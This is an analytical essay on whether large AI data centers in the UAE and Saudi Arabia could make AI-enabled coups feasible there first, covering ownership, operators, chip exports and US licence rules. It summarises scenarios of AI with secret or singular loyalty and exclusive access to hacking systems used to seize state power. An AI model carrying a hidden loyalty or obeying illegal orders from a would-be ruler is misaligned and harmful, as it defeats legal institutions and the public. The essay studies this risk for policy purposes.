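# AI Data Centers in the Gulf Monarchies and Where AI-Enabled Coups Could First Become Feasible

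## The claim and the ideas behind it

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, neither of which has an elected government, are building large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). INSS (2026), Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, reports that the two states plan to buy hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips over the coming years, quantities that only the United States and China have. The best-known project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Arab Gulf states, reports that the project has several American companies as partners and a planned capacity of one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026.

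Since 2025, a few writers on AI risk have argued that very capable AI could let one person or a small group seize a state without the soldiers and officials a coup needs today. If they are right, it may matter where AI data centers are built. Does putting them in monarchies with few checks on their rulers make AI-enabled coups feasible there first?

### What AI would change about a coup

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, bases his account of military coups on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that officers win by making the rest of the armed forces expect them to win. They take the radio station and a few key buildings, announce that the generals support them, and wait. If nobody contradicts them, undecided soldiers go along, so a small part of an army can be enough. Davidson also describes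 the executive coup, or self-coup, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on his own power, and gives Venezuela as an example. In both kinds, the plotters have always depended on people who might refuse to cooperate or might inform on them.

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, in which AI does work that would otherwise need many human supporters. A king who uses AI to watch his subjects more closely strengthens his control, but this is not a coup because he seizes no power he did not already hold. It would be a coup if a prince used AI to displace the king, or if a ruler used it to unlawfully remove the remaining limits on his power. Davidson admits that the line blurs, and said that an executive coup in China might amount to cementing the existing system.

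The fullest treatment of the subject is by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, who identify three risk factors.

An AI system has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one leader or small group over the law and institutions. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival state. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Later, the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out.

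An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. In the typical scenario, the head of an AI company has his AI workforce build the next model to favor him. That model passes the loyalty on to its successors, and the armed forces eventually deploy one of them. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed, but expected this to become much easier once AI does most AI research.

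Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a president and a few senior officials keep the strongest hacking systems to themselves. When the legislature resists him, the president uses these systems to break into the army's automated weapons, disables some, and imposes martial law with the rest.

The three are not equally useful to a head of state. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that singular loyalty could be enough by itself, since a leader can demand it in public and call it the normal chain of command. He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the field. Its most obvious use would be to work out how to get such systems into the army. This matters for the Gulf because both kinds of loyalty depend on AI already working inside ministries and armed forces. A data center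 outside Abu Dhabi does not replace any soldiers, but it could more directly provide exclusive access.

All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, which Davidson and colleagues described as far beyond the AI of April 2025. They made no claim about how many people would want to use such AI to take power. They said their account of the risk applies to autocracies as well as democracies. They wrote their remedies for democracies, but said many of the principles apply more widely.

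Some of the proposed remedies are less useful in the Gulf monarchies. One is to share powerful AI with the legislature and with representatives of all major parties, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no legal parties. Another is to train AI systems to follow the law, which protects less where the ruler can change the law by decree. Measures that a supplier can impose from outside carry over best, such as contract terms that a customer government cannot rewrite alone.

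### Chips, weights and megawatts

Frontier compute means concentrations of advanced AI chips large enough to train the most capable models or run them at very large scale. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization, says it also requires data centers, reliable energy, capital, technical talent, and undersea cables and other networks. The institute argues that the scale, cost and scarcity of this whole system translate directly into national power. The Gulf states have their own energy and capital but import the best chips.

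Training a model takes a large number of chips working together for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the numbers that make it up. The finished weights are a set of files, which anyone who holds them can copy. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading those files onto chips and giving the model questions or tasks. Someone who wanted AI help with a coup could use an existing model instead of training one. He would need the weights of a capable model, or an account with whoever runs it, and enough chips to run it many times over.

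More chips let developers run more copies of a model, and can also improve the model's answers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how developers increasingly improve a finished model by letting it use more computing power while it reasons. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues warn that sharing a model widely may not be enough, because a few people could still have exclusive access in practice if they held most of the chips needed to get the best out of it. This is the most direct link in their work between coups and large data centers.

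Megawatts measure the electricity a site can draw, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. H100-equivalents measure the computing power of a mix of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, released in 2022, that would match it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the servers, networking and cooling around it roughly double that, so one gigawatt could power about 700,000 of them. A gigawatt of newer chips would come to more H100-equivalents because they do more computation per watt.

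Davidson and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much work that many chips could do. They start from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company might have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. Each performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and Davidson and colleagues assume that 40 percent of this capacity does useful work, which gives a total of roughly 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers, and Davidson and colleagues lean toward the upper end of that range.

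The same arithmetic for 700,000 H100s gives 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or between 5,600 and 56 million workers. The low figure is about the size of a ministry's staff, and the high one is several times the population of the UAE. The range is too wide to plan around, and it assumes AI that matches people operation for operation. But a gigawatt of H100s could be a very large workforce for a small state, even though it would be less than one percent of what Epoch thought a leading company might own by 2030.

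### Government in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which chooses the president, and every president so far has been the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil. The council's major decisions need five votes, including Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's. The Federal National Council, half appointed and half chosen by voters whom the rulers select, advises on laws but cannot block them. In Saudi Arabia, the king holds final authority over lawmaking, the courts and the armed forces, and he appoints all members of the Consultative Assembly. The Basic Law of 1992 reserves the throne for the founder's descendants, and since 2022 the crown prince has also been prime minister. Oil and gas income lets both states depend far less than most on taxing their citizens. Davidson and colleagues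 worry that AI revenue could weaken other governments' reasons to answer to the public, as revenue from natural resources often does. In the Gulf, AI income would further reduce the states' reliance on taxpayers, which has been low for decades.

### The claim in five premises

With these pieces in place, the claim can take a form that evidence can test:

1. The means to seize power with AI appear first where someone can direct very capable systems at scale.
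2. Hosting large data centers gives rulers or insiders that direction, or the means to take it.
3. Gulf institutions offer few checks on such people.
4. AI would overcome what has stopped coups in the Gulf.
5. So hosting makes seizures of power feasible in the Gulf earlier than if the same machines stood elsewhere.

The fifth premise is really the conclusion, and it concerns only whether a coup is feasible, not whether any ruler, prince or officer wants to attempt one. No published work seems to make the whole argument. Several authors have argued parts of it, usually about other countries or other dangers, and the links between the parts are inferences.

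The idea that the danger lies with whoever can direct AI comes from Davidson and colleagues. They think the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. All of them command AI systems or the institutions that use them. Owning the land under a data center does not by itself give anyone that command. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a coup in the country at the frontier of AI development, which they took to be the United States, with China a possible successor. In the AXRP interview, Davidson acknowledged that a coup in a weaker country might matter less for the world's long-run future, but said it would still be awful for the people who live there. He added that the new dictator might keep power permanently by making a deal with a country like the United States.

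*If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, comes closest to describing what a government gains by hosting data centers. It warns that countries could turn chips meant for civilian use to military programs or to strengthening authoritarian rule. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also lists undemocratic countries with large data centers among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power. But the CSIS warning concerns a government that becomes stronger, whereas a faction taking over the government would need its own access to the chips.

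Tech Policy Press' *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* gives some support to the claim that checks are few. It finds that Gulf governance of AI relies mainly on national strategies and ethical guidelines that aren't binding. This evidence is about AI rules, and it leaves open whether older checks on a ruler would hold: his brothers and cousins, the other emirates, rival armed forces and a foreign protector.

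MacAskill and Moorhouse supply most of the reasoning behind the fourth premise. They write that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters who can abandon or overthrow them, and that a totally loyal automated army and police force would end that dependence. But such forces would favor whoever already controls them. They also observe that better surveillance could help expose a group plotting a coup. A Gulf ruler with good AI might therefore be harder to overthrow than his father was, while an insider who controlled the ruler's AI would be far more dangerous than any colonel. Which effect is larger depends on who runs the systems and can't be settled by general arguments about AI and autocracy.

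The conclusion itself has no direct source, only similar claims. Davidson told AXRP that countries already fairly autocratic are at "very large risk of an executive coup", because their leaders are already at least halfway to full control. He named China and Russia. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent extreme concentrations of power. That advice supports the claim about the Gulf but doesn't establish it, because a data center in an undemocratic country may still be of little use to someone plotting a coup there.

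The comparison with "elsewhere" is probably the hardest part to defend. A ministry in Abu Dhabi can rent a model that runs in Virginia, and if the model is good enough to replace the ministry's staff, it can do so from there as well as from next door. Location matters when the supplier objects and cuts off the service. At that point, unlike a distant customer, the host state (the state where the data center stands) still has the buildings and chips on its territory. Whether it could use them depends on who owns the equipment and on the operator, the company that runs the machines day to day and holds the administrator credentials.

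## Who owns, runs and may use the Gulf data centers

An AI data center usually involves several parties, and the word "hosting" doesn't distinguish their roles. One party provides the land and electricity, another owns the chips, and an operator runs the machines. Someone also holds the weights of the models that run there. A country's courts have jurisdiction over all of these parties, and customers have a contractual right to use the models. In the Gulf projects, these six things seldom belong to the same party, and each would give someone planning a coup something different.

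The electricity supplier can shut a data center down but can't control what it runs. A chip owner who has leased out the machines can take them back when the lease ends, but has no administrator password until then. The operator decides which programs run and who can log in. Anyone with a usable copy of a model's weights can run it on suitable chips without asking its developer. A court or ministry with jurisdiction can give orders to everyone else, though usually in the open, and a foreign company can appeal, stall or leave. The right to use the output looks like the weakest of these six forms of control because a supplier can cancel an account, but it may matter most in practice because an account is enough to put AI into a ministry's daily work.

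### Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is a plan for up to five gigawatts of data centers on about 26 square kilometers. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt, and the rest is only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). People often confuse the two projects, including when they report the price. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies the minister's figure to a five-gigawatt Stargate UAE, while The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) gives $30 billion for one gigawatt. The figure fits one gigawatt better, because Epoch AI's data center directory entry, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, estimates the cost of one gigawatt at $37.9 billion.

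G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, leads the campus, and its data center company Khazna is constructing the buildings. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also lists Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls G42. That doesn't give him control of OpenAI's staff or software, but OpenAI has to deal with him both as the head of its business partner and as a top security official.

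Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that people familiar with the discussions expect G42 to become an American company with mostly American investors. That would weaken Sheikh Tahnoun's control of the company, at least formally, but the buildings and power lines would stay in Abu Dhabi.

The state controls the electricity more firmly than anything else. At full load, Stargate UAE's gigawatt would use almost three times as much power as all the data centers in the country use today, and the full campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. Two state-backed utilities, Taqa and Ewec, are building a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centers. A solar and battery project due in 2027 will supply another gigawatt around the clock. The UAE doesn't yet let companies sign their own power contracts with generators, as The National points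 out, so a foreign operator has little choice but to buy from the state's utilities. The four reactors at Barakah produce about a quarter of the country's electricity. In Khaleej Times' *How Barakah nuclear plant gave UAE a head start* (2026), a G42 executive said that building this much nuclear power from scratch for the campus would have taken more than ten years.

It isn't clear whether the first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, are running. Epoch AI projected that two buildings with about 253,000 H100-equivalents would open by December 1, 2026. It based this on satellite images from November 2025, when both buildings were partly finished, and on a comparison with a similar site in the emirate of Ajman that was more than a year late. The directory entry, updated on November 18, 2026, still lists the current computing power as zero, but Epoch AI had no newer satellite image, so this is weak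 evidence that nothing is running.

Later reports suggest the buildings are close to completion. In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first batch of advanced chips had reached the country (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August, a Khazna executive told Khaleej Times that workers had enclosed both 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside, and he still expected to hand capacity over to customers that year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). But in late October The National reported that the first phase's progress was unclear, and in November Gulf News still described the site as under construction (*How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*). As of late November 2026, neither G42 nor OpenAI seems to have announced an opening, so it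 would be wrong to count Stargate UAE as operating capacity.

If the cluster opens at the size Epoch AI projects, it would do the work of between 2,000 and 20 million people, according to the method Davidson and colleagues use. That estimate assumes someone can use the whole cluster for one purpose, which depends on who has the chips, the model weights and the passwords.

Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, but it can't be sure because the reported export agreements could also make Oracle the buyer. OpenAI doesn't state in its announcement who owns the chips, where it will keep the weights or which country's law governs the contracts. It writes that the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. To do that, it will have to load some model weights onto the machines in Abu Dhabi. These could be the weights of its newest models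 or of older and smaller ones. This matters because a plotter would gain much less from stealing a model that OpenAI already sells cheaply than from stealing one that only a few people can use.

The UAE will also be a customer. OpenAI promised to help it use AI in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished site would have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports four more agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi. OpenAI still sets the terms of use and can see how a government customer uses its models, unless it has agreed otherwise.

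### How the chips were to be divided

In May 2025, the US and the UAE drafted a deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 was to get a fifth, or 100,000, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle (Malay Mail, 2025). The deal would last at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). Over that period, G42's share alone could come to between 1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

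The 80–20 ownership split between American companies and G42 is a poor guide to who uses the computing power. If Epoch AI is right about Stargate UAE, its chips come out of G42's 20 percent, but OpenAI uses them. An American company that owns chips in Abu Dhabi could likewise rent them to an Emirati ministry.

The first licenses were stricter than the draft. In October 2025, the US let Nvidia ship chips to data centers that American companies ran in the UAE, but left out G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), a G42 spokesperson objected that the company had the safeguards to own the most advanced chips as well as house them. On November 19, the US approved sales to G42 and to Saudi Arabia's Humain. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limits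 each company to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest product at the time. The Middle East Institute called this modest compared with the 500,000 under discussion.

G42 said it now had the chips for the first phase of the campus, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). That doesn't quite match Epoch AI's estimate for 200 megawatts. One GB300-generation processor does about two and a half times the work of an H100, so 35,000 would equal fewer than 90,000 H100s, about a third of the estimate. A GB300 board carries two of these processors, so if the licence is for 35,000 boards, the total doubles but still falls short. Oracle or OpenAI may be supplying the rest, or the site may open partly empty.

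G42 also told Semafor that it would use these chips to serve large cloud companies, developers of AI agents, and customers in energy, healthcare and the analysis of maps and satellite data. If so, some of the chips would serve G42's customers rather than OpenAI. G42, which Sheikh Tahnoun controls, would then be the operator as well as the owner, and would have four of the six things at once: the building, the chips, the passwords and the right to decide who uses the chips. The number of chips G42 runs on these terms may be the most important unpublished figure about the campus.

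In July 2026, the US dropped the licence requirement for approved buyers in the UAE, so G42 can buy without one until about April 2027. It is unclear whether the 80–20 split still binds anyone.

### Microsoft in the UAE

Microsoft runs its own machines in the UAE and has described them in more detail than OpenAI has described Stargate UAE. In November 2025, it said it planned to spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029. This includes the $1.5 billion it paid in 2024 for a minority stake in G42, which came with a board seat for Microsoft's president. Each company has influence over the other, because G42 needs Microsoft's technology and reputation and Microsoft rents buildings from G42's subsidiary.

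Microsoft also distinguished between the chips it had and those it was allowed to import. It had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, the model before the H100, under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025, the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 26,000 H100s, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects from the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. Microsoft and G42 then announced another 200 megawatts of data center capacity, which Khazna was to deliver by the end of 2026. The Hindustan Times story lists Microsoft among the companies that no longer need separate licences for such projects.

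Microsoft owns and runs its chips in the UAE and holds copies of the models it offers there, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An official in Abu Dhabi who wanted to misuse the chips would therefore have to win over or bypass Microsoft's staff. American law also applies to Microsoft wherever its servers are. The UAE has the territory, the electricity and, through Khazna, some of the buildings.

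### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia put its AI plans into a single company, Humain, in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the country's main sovereign wealth fund, owns it, and the crown prince chairs both. Humain has no American company between its management and the ruler's circle, whereas Stargate UAE has OpenAI and Oracle. But so far Humain has far fewer machines than its announcements might suggest.

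Humain now aims for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). American companies have announced roles in many of its projects. Middle East AI News' *UAE, US on verge of 500,000 AI chip annual quota deal* reports more than $40 billion of Saudi data center and chip deals in May 2025, with AMD, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Nvidia, Qualcomm and others. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, agreed with Humain to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI zone". In November 2025, Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced a data center of up to 500 megawatts, which Humain would build and xAI would use. These figures come from announced plans and deals, so they are little guide to how much capacity exists.

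Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have 100 megawatts under construction at Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development, out of 360 planned for the first phase. The Dutch cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 of those 100 megawatts, and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that the capacity should start in stages from the end of 2027. Humain has other sites, but it is hard to see how 100 megawatts starting that late fits with a target of 1.7 gigawatts for 2027.

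By September 2026, Humain had launched a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips and switched on a cluster of AMD chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The company said the Nvidia machines already served Saudi government bodies and businesses, but did not say how many megawatts they drew. There were probably few of them, because Humain planned its first large batch, about 6,000 B300s drawing 14 megawatts, for the last quarter of 2026. That batch would have about as much computing power as 15,000 H100s. Another 21,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, drawing 70 megawatts, should follow from mid-2027, and an unnamed American client has reserved 50 of those megawatts.

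Licences could also slow Humain down. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other state in the Middle East has the exemption that the UAE won in July 2026. Humain therefore still needs Washington's approval, and it isn't clear whether the licence it has for 35,000 GB300s also covers the faster chips it has ordered for 2027.

The table compares the main projects. "Not public" means that the companies have not disclosed the arrangement in their main announcements.

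| | Stargate UAE | Microsoft in the UAE | Humain and DataVolt at Oxagon | Humain's cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Abu Dhabi; Khazna's buildings, state utilities | UAE; Khazna's buildings for the planned 200 MW, state utilities | Neom; DataVolt will own the site | Saudi Arabia; details not public |
| Chips | Probably G42, in Epoch AI's view | Microsoft | Nebius for its part; the rest not public | Humain |
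| Day-to-day operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft | DataVolt for the site, Nebius for its machines | Humain |
| Model weights | OpenAI's models; which ones it will keep there is not public | Microsoft, for the models it offers | Nebius and its customers, for their part | Humain for its own models; the rest not public |
| Jurisdiction | UAE; US law also binds OpenAI and Oracle | UAE; US law also binds Microsoft | Saudi Arabia; Dutch and EU law also bind Nebius | Saudi Arabia |
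| Right to use the output | OpenAI and its customers, including UAE agencies | Microsoft's cloud customers | Nebius's customers, for up to 50 MW | Saudi government bodies, companies and other customers |
| Status in late 2026 | Under construction; no confirmed opening | Some chips running; 200 MW more announced | 100 MW under construction | Running; size not public |

So far, the Gulf states have the most control over their smaller computing clusters. Humain's cloud service comes closest to putting all six things under one government, but in late 2026 it was probably less than a tenth the size of Stargate UAE's first phase. The much larger cluster in Abu Dhabi will have American operators. For now, this counts against the second premise, that hosting lets rulers or insiders direct very capable AI. It would count for less if G42 kept many chips for itself or if Humain came near its targets.

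### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up some jurisdiction over data centers on its territory. The idea comes from Estonia, which keeps backup copies of important state records in a data center in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 treaty, Luxembourg's officials can't enter Estonia's part of the building without Estonia's consent. The arrangement is called a "data embassy" because embassies have similar protection.

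In April 2025, the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend this to companies. The draft describes three arrangements. In the first, a foreign government could have a data center for its own use, with immunities agreed by treaty. In the second, a company could run a data center under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In the third, an ordinary provider could place its customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's court orders.

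The regulator published the draft for public comment, and in late 2025 it was still a draft with no legal force. Passing it would not by itself create any data embassies, because arrangements for whole data centers also need an agreement with each foreign government. Until both are in place, a data center in Saudi Arabia is under Saudi law, wherever its customers are from.

A data embassy would make it harder for a Saudi ministry to demand data or machines through the courts. An American operator could answer that American law forbids it to comply, and a ministry that insisted would be breaking a treaty, which is an obstacle for a government that wants to keep its foreign investors. But the land, the power lines and the police outside would still be Saudi, and the king could repeal the embassy's legal protection by decree. Ordinary embassies have the same weakness. They mostly remain safe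 because host states have reasons to leave them alone, but those reasons might not hold during a struggle for the throne.

### Gulf stakes in AI developers

The Gulf states can also seek influence over AI by buying stakes in the companies that make it. MGX, an investment company that G42 and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala set up in 2024, has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Gulf News reports that MGX closed a new fund of almost $50 billion in 2026, and that Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Humain has also invested in xAI. In November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a new OpenAI funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

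Sheikh Tahnoun controls the company that is building Stargate UAE and that probably owns its chips. He also chairs MGX, a fund that owns part of the company that will use those chips.

A minority shareholder gets no access to a developer's model weights or internal systems and can't tell engineers how to train a model. It would also be poorly placed to arrange a secret loyalty, which needs people deep inside the company. But the company may listen to what the shareholder wants. In July 2025, Wired published a message in which Dario Amodei explained to Anthropic's staff why the company would seek money from the Gulf. He wanted purely financial investors, but admitted that the prospect of more money later could give them some soft power. A developer that needs another $20 billion may find it harder to refuse an investor's government a customized model or looser terms of use. Nobody seems to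 have shown that this has happened.

A fund's influence over a developer depends on how badly the developer needs its money. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and a company that can raise money from the public has less reason to please any one fund. Influence through data centers is different, because a company that has spent billions on a building in Abu Dhabi can't easily move it.

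### How much of the world's compute, and what it gives the host

The Gulf still has a small share of the world's AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025 and China had 14 percent. That left about 11 percent for everyone else, including less than 5 percent for the European Union. The Gulf states shared the rest with countries such as Britain and Japan, so they probably had a few percent at most.

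Stargate UAE's first phase will do little to change this. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was already running about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips on more than 200 megawatts by December 2025. The Abu Dhabi site would at best reach similar power a year later. If the full five-gigawatt campus and Humain's three gigawatts were both ready by 2030, they would make up less than 8 percent of the more than 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects AI data centers to use worldwide by then. Both projects could also be delayed, and the UAE is already redesigning its campus after Iranian strikes.

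Electricity may limit the Gulf as well. The Gulf countries together generated a little over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the Gulf can support data centers on the scale the world will need, although they rank the UAE as the most profitable of ten countries to build in, before accounting for the war. A typical project in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, two months less than in the United States.

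The Gulf's share of world compute affects whether the region could be among the first places with the most capable AI. It matters less for whether someone could use AI against the government of a state as small as the UAE, which has about a million citizens.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host government doesn't automatically control models on foreign-operated machines, and that a local copy of a model falls behind without updates from its developer. They also argue that physical presence gives the host leverage it wouldn't have over a remote supplier. The host can require foreign companies to take local partners, keep data in the country, pay taxes and share knowledge. It can also more easily inspect and bargain with a company that has already spent money on a building there.

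Both seem right about Stargate UAE, where the UAE has a local partner in nearly every part of the project but the announced operators are American. Their point about control fits Humain's cloud service less well, because the host's own company runs the machines there. Updates also matter more to an economy than to a coup. A company using a year-old model may lose customers, but a plotter who needs help for three weeks could manage with that model if it was good enough on the first day.

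The leverage of host governments is harder to judge. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to build more data centers, write in their introduction that the countries hosting them will shape who controls AI. Their discussion of foreign-owned machines supports the weaker claim that a host government can win concessions, some of them important, by bargaining with a company that knows what it is giving up. They also suggest that a country with even a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure could do real damage by credibly threatening to take it offline. The Gulf could reach that share in the 2030s, but the power to turn machines off is of little use to someone who wants to use them.

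A say in who can log in is the kind of leverage that might help him. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the UAE government's head of cyber security said in November 2026 that data centers must be secure "as sovereign assets" and that protection has to cover every vendor with remote access. This is sensible advice in a country at risk of attack, and American officials would probably say much the same about their own data centers. But if it led to state officials approving an operator's staff or watching their connections, the government would be much closer to controlling the data centers than a landlord usually is.

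Nearly all of this leverage belongs to the government, or to the few people who can speak for it. A ruler can hold up permits and electricity until a foreign company agrees to his terms, but a colonel or a minor prince can't, and anyone he asked for help at OpenAI or Microsoft would become a witness. Sheikh Tahnoun is unusual because his posts give him both the business relationship and part of the state's authority. Someone without such a position would find a data center outside Abu Dhabi about as hard to use as one in Texas.

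## US conditions on chip exports and whether they guard against a coup

The UAE and Saudi Arabia buy their best chips from American companies, which need US government permission to export them. Washington can therefore set conditions on how buyers guard the chips, whom they rent them to and what they report. Such conditions would weaken the second premise if they kept a ruler or an insider from using a data center for his own purposes. But US officials wrote the conditions mainly to keep chips away from China, and in July 2026 they let the UAE's armed forces buy the most advanced chips without a licence.

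### The rules from 2023 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which American goods need an export licence. Since November 2023, it has required one for advanced AI chips bound for certain groups of countries, which Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists. One group, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, included both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* reports that BIS also began to require licences for sending these chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

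The US conditions were meant to stop diversion, the unauthorized transfer of controlled chips, or of access to them, to a barred party such as a Chinese firm. Smugglers can divert chips by re-exporting servers, but a data center can also divert access without moving any hardware, by renting computing time to a Chinese customer over the internet.

The Biden administration supported Microsoft's April 2024 purchase of a stake in G42, partly because the deal pushed G42 to cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei. The two companies backed the deal with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement's text is not public, but the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as setting binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

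In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of chips most of them could import. It would also have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. American cloud companies seeking general approval could have placed no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies. These limits came closer to a safeguard against coups than any US rule since, because they would have restricted how much computing power could be located in the Gulf as well as who could rent it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

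President Trump visited the Gulf that same week, and the US and the UAE announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership". Neither government has published the agreement. The Abu Dhabi campus has to meet "robust US security standards", according to the summary in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). The Commerce Department said the two governments will tighten checks on who uses the computing power, which they reserve for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. The White House said the UAE would also invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

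Saudi Arabia signed a broad economic partnership with the US on the same trip and a memorandum on AI in November 2025. The White House said the memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence.

When the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain that month, it required both to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said BIS would monitor compliance but has not published the requirements. Microsoft's licences for its own data centers in the UAE aren't public either. *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) reports that one term requires Microsoft to restrict access to the site for people from embargoed countries or blacklisted organizations.

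The biggest change came in July 2026. BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes long-standing NATO allies. AI chips for the UAE still need a licence by default, but the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempts sales in which the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

- eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries
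- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027
- all UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, with no end date

State-owned companies and government contractors need their own approval. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the deadline or apply again. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define this phrase.

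In November 2026, BIS issued another rule, on remote access, which requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center anywhere that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

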